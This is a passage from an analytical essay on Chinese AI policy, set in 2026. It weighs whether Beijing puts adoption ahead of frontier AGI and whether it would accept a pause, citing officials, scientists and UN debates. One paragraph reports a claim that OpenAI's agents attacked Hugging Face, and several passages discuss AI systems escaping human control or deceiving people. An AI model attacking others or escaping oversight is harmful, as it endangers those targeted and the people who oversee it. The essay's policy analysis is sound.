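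The same plan shows why adoption and AGI shouldn't be treated as alternatives. Chongqing funds an institute for general AI, which is supposed to develop systems that generalise across fields and keep learning on their own, and then apply them in emergency services, medicine and transport. But the 13 indicators the city will use to judge its progress count things like computing power, datasets, companies and conferences, and none measures how capable a model is.

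### Progress by late 2026

The best-documented progress is in consumer use. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports more than 700 million by the end of June 2026. About three-quarters of users ask the tools questions, and about a third use them for work summaries, minutes or slides. Companies paid for some of this growth. People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others spent tens of billions of yuan subsidising AI services, including very cheap drinks for people who ordered through an assistant.

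Industrial use is harder to judge. At a conference in December 2026, an industry ministry official said that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above an official size threshold had adopted AI, and that companies had shipped over 100 million smart devices in the first half of the year (Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)). In July, another official had also said "over 30 per cent", but for major large and medium-sized enterprises. Because the figures cover different groups, they don't show whether adoption rose between July and December. They also don't show how deeply these companies use AI. A factory with one camera that checks for scratches might count the same as one that plans its whole production with AI. The core industry's reported value of 1.2 trillion yuan is the same figure that officials had estimated for 2025.

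None of these numbers is the adoption rate in AI Plus, so they can't show whether China will reach 70 per cent in 2027.

In 2025 both Singer and Sheehan doubted that the plan would work, largely because China lacked the money. Sheehan cited data showing that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Local governments, which paid for much of the earlier campaigns, had lost income from land sales. The shortage of investment has since eased a great deal. Global Times reports that an institute under China's internet information centre put AI investment in the first half of 2026 at about 250 billion yuan, or 182 per cent of the total for all of 2025. The number of deals was only 78 per cent of the 2025 total, so the average deal was more than twice as large as in 2025. That suggests much of the money went to a few big companies, and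 perhaps not to the small specialists who would fit AI into a clinic or a machine shop.

Their other objection still holds. Singer points out that mobile payments already worked when Internet Plus began, whereas a hospital needs months or years of development to fit AI to its procedures and legal duties. Sheehan cites another newsletter, which described the rush by state companies and local governments to use DeepSeek in 2025 as "shallow, narrow, and slow". Scattered uses and high deployment costs were still among the problems raised at the December conference.

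### Why adoption appeals to the leadership

China's old sources of growth, especially property, have weakened, and its leaders want higher productivity to replace them. Xi's slogan for this is "new quality productive forces", which Sheehan explains as using technology to get more output from the same labour and capital across China's industrial economy. Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's work report for 2026, similarly described AI Plus as a way to open up new space for growth. AI models contribute to this goal only when they are put to use, however well they score on benchmarks.

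China expects an advantage in manufacturing. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises an April 2026 working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who argue that China treats AI as an input to production and hopes it will amplify what the country already does well. Their main case is UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker. Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan to bring the company into the city's car supply chains, and UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. In a follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, officials want "three to five" general-purpose large models in deep use across the sector. They seem to regard strong general models as tools for industry, which needs a few of them.

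An ageing workforce gives the leadership another reason to promote adoption. In AI Plus, the State Council calls for agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and it mentions elderly care under both consumption and livelihoods. But Singer put youth unemployment above 17 per cent in 2025, and taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's driverless cars. The State Council therefore asked officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. If job losses became a political problem, the leadership could slow adoption for reasons unrelated to AGI.

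Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect adoption to help China move away from growth based on cheap exports. Chen and Rithmire are less sure, and warn that AI could add even more productive capacity while demand at home stays weak, which would lower prices and create pressure to export the surplus, as happened with solar panels. Either way, the leadership has strong economic reasons to want AI in use, none of which depends on AGI.

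### Doubts about the route to AGI

The adoption reading also relies on what Chinese advisers believe. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of the influential ones see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. If that is right, a crash programme to train ever larger language models would be a poor investment, and it would make more sense to use the existing ones. Sheehan quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote that the next stage of generative AI was application scenarios, not AGI.

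Some remarks are about priorities, though they can sound like doubts about AGI. Pan Helin, an economist on an industry ministry advisory committee, told National Business Daily in October 2026 that China should not become absorbed in pure theory and a contest over model size. He wanted limited resources to go where they would quickly produce value and useful data. Someone could agree with this and still expect large models to reach AGI one day. Bai Chong-En, a Tsinghua University economist who sits on China's top political advisory body, takes a milder position. He wants investment in foundation models to continue but thinks finding strong uses for them is more important.

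Research policy is better evidence that officials doubt large language models will lead to AGI. The State Council wants researchers to explore several technical paths, and the industry ministry said in December 2026 that it would encourage brain-inspired AI and world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves (24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026)). Officials would have less reason to support these alternatives if they were sure that large language models would be enough. But supporting several approaches also suggests that they care about reaching AGI.

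These doubts are probably the least durable reason to think China puts adoption ahead of AGI. The economic motives will last for years, but advisers can change their minds after one impressive model, as Allen Zhu nearly did.

### Open-weight models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes far more sense if the aim is wide use than if it is to get ahead and stay there, since rivals can study and copy the models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep patients' records on site and adapt the model to its work without paying a licence fee. In AI Plus, the State Council supports open-source communities and wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to them.

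Open release also helps China abroad. Developers who build on a Chinese model add tools and improvements to its ecosystem, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the goodwill from open release makes government support unlikely to fade soon. The industry ministry said in July 2026 that downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion (Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026)). Downloads can overstate use, because an automated system can fetch the same model many times, but the models have clearly spread widely.

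A company that is behind can give its models away to win users who would otherwise pay the leader, and it has less of an advantage to lose by doing so. Open release therefore fits a strategy of catching up as well as one of promoting adoption.

The policy may also be changing. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, including some related to large models and agents. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said the listed technologies could help someone attack critical infrastructure. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It is less clear whether a laboratory could still publish a new model that used a listed technology.

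### Adoption is not caution

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that China is not racing to AGI, is taking real steps on safety, and has a strong appetite for cooperation on risks. All three claims may be true, but the last two don't follow from the first. A government might neglect AGI because it finds the idea implausible, in which case it would have little reason to fear it. ChinaTalk's believer likewise says that people who don't expect transformative AI have no reason to worry about its existential risks. Advisers' doubts about AGI therefore support the adoption reading and, if anything, weaken the caution reading.

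ChinaTalk's sceptic also conflates the two, citing slow chatbot licensing and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's disavowal of "unrestrained international competition" as evidence that China isn't racing. Slow licensing shows that Beijing will delay chatbots to control what they tell the public, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would stop a laboratory from training a larger model.

A government that puts adoption first also has a reason to oppose a pause, because it wants better models for its applications. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without error about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 82 per cent. A modest improvement in a model can therefore decide whether a factory is willing to use it. The State Council wants agents nearly everywhere by 2030 and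 explicitly asks for models that handle complex tasks better. An official who has never thought about superintelligence could conclude from those targets that halting training would be a mistake.

How strongly that official should object to a pause depends on what is holding adoption back. If the models aren't reliable enough, a pause would slow adoption immediately. If the difficulty is fitting AI into hospitals and factories, as Singer and Sheehan argue, a pause would do much less harm, because there would still be years of useful work to do with existing models. So Beijing could put adoption first and still either support or oppose a pause.

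### Whether adoption feeds the frontier

People who think China puts the frontier first can accept almost everything above and still argue, as Johnson does, that adoption supports frontier work. Applications bring in money and generate data that improves the next model. They also need computing power, which justifies building more data centres and enlarges the market for Chinese chips. The State Council said something similar in October 2026, that applications should drive innovation. Pan gives the example of smart cars, whose road data continually improves the systems that drive them.

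The argument is plausible, but each step has a weakness. Subsidising milk tea costs a company money before it brings any in, and a company that gives away its model weights has to find its income elsewhere. Data from a production line will improve a system that inspects parts, but it may do little for general reasoning. Data from coding assistants and office agents looks more useful for frontier models, because those tasks are closer to what laboratories are trying to improve. A country could therefore gain less for its frontier research from putting AI in every factory than from having a few million programmers use a good coding agent.

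State budgets, like the use of scarce chips, would help show which reading is right. If the goal is adoption, the state should lose interest in funding training runs that don't lead to better products. If the goal is the frontier, it should keep funding them even when cheaper models meet the needs of every ministry and factory. The targets Beijing sets for local officials would also help, since the officials' careers depend on them. Adding a required level of model capability to the adoption rate in those targets would be a real change. It would also be a real change if Beijing kept the best Chinese models closed when releasing them would spread AI faster at home, although after the October draft it could always cite security as the reason.

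## The case that China is cautious and could accept limits

The case that Beijing is cautious needs its own evidence, because Beijing could doubt AGI without fearing it. The fullest collection is MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo of quotations from officials and scientists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding a willing partner in Beijing. It published the memo in April and revised it in July, arguing in both versions that China has signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017.

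That is a modest claim. MIRI doesn't say that China would accept a halt, and a government can engage on governance for years without giving anything up.

For the July edition, MIRI added a speech Xi had just given in Shanghai and remarks by Chinese academics on Senator Sanders's panel. It also dropped a quotation from The Economist that it had used in April, about the "third plenum", a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024. The magazine saw the plenum as Xi's clearest signal yet that he "takes the doomers' concerns seriously", because the leadership had listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters.

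MIRI was probably right to drop the magazine's guess about Xi's beliefs, because by July it had Xi's own words, which are better evidence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the same decision more cautiously. The leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety but left open which risks it should cover. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is a doomer's concern.

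### What Xi and Ding have said

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same speech he urged the Politburo to seize the lead in AI, and only one of the six paragraphs in Xinhua's report is mainly about risk.

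Xi's language became stronger in 2026. In January he addressed the Politburo on future industries. The first official report, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only a brief line about guarding "against related risks". In the full text, published in Qiushi four months later, Xi also tells officials to prepare for technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data. Either Xinhua cut the longer warning in January or someone added it afterwards, but by June the Party's editors had chosen to publish it.

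Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" in a speech to the country's leading scientists on 8 July. The consultancy reads this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xinhua's English report on the speech, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), does not include the phrase. It lists AI first among the frontier fields that need major projects, and warns only in general terms about keeping science secure and controllable. The stronger words seem to have been meant for the audience at home. This is slight evidence that Xi is sincere, because if Beijing talked about AI risk mainly to impress foreigners, it would probably have used the stronger words in English.

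Nine days later, Xi gave the keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi 2026), and asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this is his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a catch-all list, whereas Xi made it the second of his four main points.

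The rest of the speech is less encouraging for anyone hoping for a limit. Right after his call for human control, Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, almost certainly a complaint about American export controls. He wants the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". MIRI quotes his call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" but leaves out the start of the sentence, where he asks countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards. A country could join such a framework and keep training models as fast as before.

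Xi's concrete promises were about development. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up application centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. He did not mention a pause or a slowdown.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had used sharper language at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He said China would not "engage in excessive international competition". (MIRI quotes him from a video as saying "reckless competition", which is presumably the interpreter's wording and is stronger than the official version.)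 He also thought the United Nations' work on nuclear safety and biosecurity offered valuable experience. That comparison is the part of his answer that best supports the caution reading, because governments have accepted limits on what they may build in both fields.

Ding's best-known line is that a driver on an expressway would not feel safe pressing the gas pedal without knowing that the brake worked. In the version that China Daily (2025) printed, a driver without control of the brakes "can't confidently press the accelerator". In both versions, Ding wants good brakes so that China can drive fast, which people who quote the line as a call for restraint tend to miss. He also said that China was confident of managing AI with its existing rules, and that it was developing AI mainly to modernise the economy and improve people's lives. That aim fits the adoption reading better than the caution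 reading.

### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, published in January 2026 by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what each of them means by control. Readers who know the Western debate will probably take the term more narrowly, to mean an AI system escaping its developers.

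Arcesati points out that "controllability", a staple of Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi was probably talking about AI systems going wrong. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But she thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended. The day before the keynote, the Party's main theoretical journal ran an essay that she thinks leans towards a broader idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

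Whether China would want a pause depends largely on which risks Xi has in mind. If he fears a model that outwits its developers, it makes sense to stop training more capable ones. If he fears foreign software in Chinese power stations or chatbots that spread forbidden ideas, he needs domestic technology and tighter censorship, neither of which requires Chinese laboratories to slow their training.

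### What the scientists want

Chinese scientists have been much more explicit. Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that he signed because companies were rushing into large models while few people talked about how to guard against the risks (Shen, 2023). He thought six months was necessary, but not enough to think the risks through and prepare for them. He also suggested that AI might be a more urgent problem than climate change.

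Two months after the pause letter, Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was about how serious the danger is, so a person could sign it and still oppose a pause.

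Zeng has continued to argue for slowing down. In October 2025 another open letter called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, and a People's Daily commentator later interviewed him on the subject. In excerpts published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk something irreversible. He adds that the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Those countries would include China as well as the United States. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

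Seven months later the same newspaper called American proposals for a slower pace "self-serving". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zeng was talking about superintelligence and wanted an international institution to coordinate governance, while the American proposal came with tighter curbs on Chinese developers. Still, it is striking that the state press printed an argument for slowing down when a Chinese scientist made it and Washington was not asking for anything.

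Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the group, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tsinghua AIR lists five meetings since October 2023, two of them in China. At the first, in Oxford, the scientists called for coordinated global action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity. Xue Lan signed two of the dialogues' first three statements. He and Yao also co-wrote a 2024 article in Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

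People who worry about the same danger can ask for different things. On the Sanders panel in April 2026, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented". If Zeng is right, it makes sense not to build superintelligence until someone finds a way to make it safe. Addressing Xue's complaint would require better agreements, which might limit training or only set common testing standards.

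Open letters are signed only by people who choose to sign them, so the signatures can't show what most Chinese researchers think about slowing down, let alone the Chinese public. But a few scientists may be enough to change policy if the leadership listens to them. Singer and colleagues note that new ideas often reach Chinese officials mainly through academics.

### The safety association and its access to power

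The scientists' main achievement so far is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. Their concerns first influenced policy in 2021, when an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Officials at the time worried more about what AI might say to the public. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the same summit, and several Chinese experts began to want one too.

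They took more than a year to get it. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in public. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The association finally launched in February 2025, at an event on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, which is when the Carnegie study came out.)

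CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It is not a full equivalent of the British institute, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

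Singer and colleagues found that the association is well connected but saw little sign that it has authority. Xue advises the State Council, and Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who helped to launch the association, said that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government she meant, though it might be the economic planning agency. They think Beijing's backing comes mainly from a wish to take part in international discussions, and they describe the safety advocates as a minority in policy circles that care more about growth. The association's leaders can probably get officials to listen, but nothing in the study suggests that they could delay a training run.

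Singer and colleagues see a hint of influence in Xi's Politburo speech of April 2025, two months after the launch, because he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This evidence is weaker than it seemed at the time, because Xi has since used the same formula for future industries in general and for the security risks of all science, so it needn't reflect anything AI scientists told him. His more recent talk of losing control is closer to what Yao and Zeng have been saying, and would be a better sign of their influence.

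The study also proposed that if top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and concrete commitments followed, that would suggest the association had influence at home. In the line MIRI quotes from his speech there, Premier Li Qiang called for a governance framework with "broad consensus", which has little to do with frontier safety. Xi did engage with the subject a year later, but he did not commit to limiting anything.

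The association's founders had asked for more than that in Paris. They wanted governments to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is a proposal for limits, although they didn't say who would decide that a model was dangerous or what would happen once it crossed a threshold.

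The association's supporters also oppose some limits. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models against Bengio, who has warned that publishing the most powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She granted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. She may be right, but Chinese companies would have lost the most from the restriction she opposed.

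### From concern to a pause

Even if Xi is sincere and means what Western scientists mean by loss of control, he would need to believe more than that to accept a pause. He would have to think that the danger comes from training more capable models rather than from careless use of existing ones, and that halting is a better remedy than close supervision. He would also have to trust the United States to stop, on terms that didn't leave China permanently behind.

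Official statements so far suggest that Beijing favors supervising AI development. The measures they describe, such as monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all allow training to continue until something goes wrong. The statement in MIRI's collection that comes closest to endorsing a halt is a 2023 remark by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, that people should be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". He was calling for the ability to stop, which falls short of agreeing to a pause. Neither edition of the collection quotes an official who endorsed a pause, though MIRI had every reason to include one.

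Those who see China as cautious can fairly reply that governments seldom announce a concession before anyone has offered something in return, and for most of this period Washington wasn't offering. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Chinese officials' silence on a pause in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a serious proposal.

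They can also point to a limit that Beijing has already accepted. In November 2024 Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This was a small concession, since no general wants to hand over that control, and it did not affect the training of models. But it shows that Xi will agree with an American president to limit AI when he thinks the danger is plain and he has little to give up.

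Whether he would accept a limit that required China to give up more may depend on how close Chinese models get to the frontier. Lu argues that Chinese leaders saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and became more attentive as they caught up. If so, Beijing should grow more cautious as its laboratories improve. We would expect the opposite if Beijing were restrained only because it was behind. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese leaders may worry more about a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory than about a foreign one that most citizens can't use, and that a major incident could quickly turn their attention from innovation to risk.

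Lu also gives a less flattering explanation, which is that a country that wants to lead on global AI governance has to show that it shares other people's concerns. She doesn't say which motive is stronger. Either would produce much the same speeches, and it would be possible to tell them apart only when safety measures hurt Chinese companies.

Some of those companies have made promises of their own. Zhipu joined an international pledge in May 2024 to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Zhipu still planned the self-training system it announced in September 2026. The pledge did not require it to hold back, since a company can promise to act at a threshold and still move quickly towards it.

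Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects Xi's keynote to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, while China keeps competing vigorously. That seems the most likely form of Chinese caution in the near future. Laboratories could still train any model they could afford, as long as they didn't release the dangerous ones. To limit training itself, officials would have to adopt something like the association's warning thresholds and require a laboratory to stop when its model crossed one.

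## What China has said at the United Nations

In MIRI's collection, the closest thing to an official endorsement of a halt is Zhang Jun's remark about a "stop button", made at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. The Council's verbatim record has "pause button" instead. Zhang spoke in Chinese, so the English word is a translator's choice, and his meaning is much the same with either. He linked the button to evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle, but he didn't say that the time to press it was near, or who would judge when it had come.

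Elsewhere in the speech, he warned that AI's effects might exceed human understanding and that the technology could run away "like a wild horse" ("runaway horse" in news agency reports). He wanted governments to make sure that risks beyond human control did not occur. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That request supports the caution reading better than the button does, because it covers development as well as use. But he didn't say which technologies were too risky, and a company could easily decide that its own were not.

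The second of Zhang's five principles covered control. Under the first, on ethics, he said each country should be free to design AI rules that suited its own conditions. Under two others, he attacked developed countries that formed "small clubs" and obstructed other countries' technology. He very likely meant the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China nine months earlier.

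Zhang asked the Security Council only to study AI in conflicts and to add to the UN's tools for peace. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went further and proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Zeng Yi, who briefed the meeting as an independent expert, also went further. He warned of human extinction and suggested a Council working group. Zhang thanked Zeng but did not take up the suggestion.

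### From control to capacity-building

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) quote the Chinese mission's summary of it in *Framing AI at the UN*, a study from the University of Lodz in Poland. The resolution calls for AI that puts people first, practical help for developing countries and a stronger voice for those countries in AI governance. It also calls for an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase China can cite when it argues against export controls.

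The resolution is about who gets to use AI, and the summary mentions neither a pause nor human control. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Chinese mission was proud that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus and took this as proof of China's leading role. But since no government opposed the resolution, including the American one, it probably calls for little from any of them.

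China followed it up within two months by holding a workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, also offered developing countries training courses and help with infrastructure. In a Security Council debate that December, Fu Cong, who had replaced Zhang as ambassador, called AI a double-edged sword and said that its military use concerned the future of all mankind. He also condemned "small circles", as China had condemned small clubs in 2023.

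In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, spoke for China at two UN meetings on AI. The first, on the 24th, was a Security Council debate on AI and international peace. The second, on the 25th, was the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that includes all UN members. At the launch, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, set out five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. He said every country should have a right to develop AI, and he warned against "overstretching" national security and against AI as an instrument of hegemony. In that speech he did not mention a pause, a slowdown, loss of control or even human control.

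People hoping for limits on AI can cite one part of Ma's speech, his praise for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly had just created. By September 2026 its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, was telling the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". A government that wanted to suppress discussion of those dangers would have had reason to keep such a panel weak or prevent it. But the panel can only advise, so China gave up nothing by supporting it.

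### September 2026

Far more governments were interested in AI a year later. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's annual debate, counted 128 delegations that raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Security Council met on 23 September, less than two weeks after American proposals for a slowdown appeared.

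France had called the meeting. According to Xinhua, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this means slowing AI development whenever that ability falls behind.

Fu said nothing like it, at least in Xinhua's Chinese summary of his speech. He spoke of "inherent" as well as secondary risks, a distinction Xi had also made in Shanghai in July, so he allowed for dangers that arise in the models themselves. But the remedies he named were better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Like the remedies in Xi's speeches, these would let training continue.

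Fu mentioned human control when discussing military AI. He asked governments to develop it cautiously, avoid an arms race, and ensure that humans always keep the final decision. Much like Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, this concerns who decides to use force. It doesn't address loss of control. Xi came closer to that subject at the White House the next day, when he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

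Fu spent much of his speech on exclusion. He defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and attacked those who built exclusive small circles (a "petty us-versus-them clique" in the news agency dpa-AFX's translation) and made others take sides. Fu argued that such circles would endanger global security by splitting technical standards and leaving systems unable to work together. On this account, one of the main dangers comes from American policy towards China rather than from powerful models.

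Fu also said that technology giants should fight misinformation and hate speech, obey the law and accept public oversight. In 2023 Zhang had asked such companies not to develop technologies with serious negative consequences, but the reports of Fu's speech contain no such request. The change may mean little, since the two men were speaking on different occasions. Within China, by contrast, Xi's language on AI risk grew stronger in 2026.

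One possible reason is that the earlier words had become riskier to repeat. In 2023 Chinese models were well behind, no government was proposing a slowdown, and a Chinese ambassador could talk about pause buttons without being asked when China would pause. By September 2026 a similar remark would have sounded like a reply to Amodei.

Han Zheng, China's vice president, addressed the General Assembly three days after Fu. In *Address by Chinese Vice President Han Zheng at general debate*, Han (2026) proposed four steps for the world to take and mentioned AI in one sentence, under the second step, on development. He called for a "people-centered approach", AI "for the positive and for good", a narrower digital divide and development that benefits everyone. Under the fourth step, he named cyberspace, outer space and the polar regions as areas where the UN should improve the rules, but did not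 name AI.

Other leaders said more about AI risk than Han did. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Guterres, the secretary-general, asked governments to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight, and that Brazil's President Lula accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". Han may have been avoiding trouble with Washington, where Xi had just met Trump. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China, as usual, uses UN speech to promote global development* (2026), also found his remarks on Iran mild and noted that he never mentioned Taiwan directly. His silence on AI risk is therefore weak evidence about Chinese AI policy.

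Fu returned to the subject in November 2026, in a Council debate on settling disputes at a time of rapid technological change. According to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, he said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also escalate conflicts, and that people should manage them responsibly. His requests were nearly the same as those in Ma's speech: a right for all countries to use technology peacefully, no overstretching of national security, no technological barriers, and the UN as the main channel. His reported remarks contain nothing comparable to a text in Qiushi that month, which warned Chinese readers that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

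### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Security Council might have heard about loss of control from the companies that train China's models. Two days before the September meeting, Reuters reported that the Council had invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend and that plans could still change. On the day of the meeting, Zhang (2026) still expected both companies to brief the Council. Zhang's Global Times article, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quoted Chinese experts who saw this as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in global discussions.

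Neither company appears to have spoken. A report published after the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists four invited speakers: Bengio, Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Xinhua would have had good reason to mention a Chinese company if one had spoken. A Reuters report in Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, lists executives from the same three companies and no others. Both are press reports rather than the Council's verbatim record.

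None of them explains the absence. The companies may have had too little notice, or preferred to avoid a debate about slowing down, or known that Beijing would rather have its ambassador speak for China. Before the meeting, Reuters reported that the heads of leading Chinese developers rarely discuss in public whether their models could deceive people or escape control, and that they had stayed largely silent since the American debate intensified that month. Appearing in New York would have forced them either to agree with their American rivals or to contradict them in front of the Council.

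Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said it did so because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This was good publicity for Chinese open models, and it suited Fu, who called for more open-source development in his own speech. It is also slightly at odds with the view that Chinese AI is more tightly controlled.

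Amodei offered the Council proposals that were easier to accept than a slowdown. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists "narrow" agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. Fu asked governments to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, which overlaps with the ban. If China and the American laboratories could have agreed on anything that day, it was probably on preventing such misuse, which would not have slowed anyone's training.

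### What the Americans said

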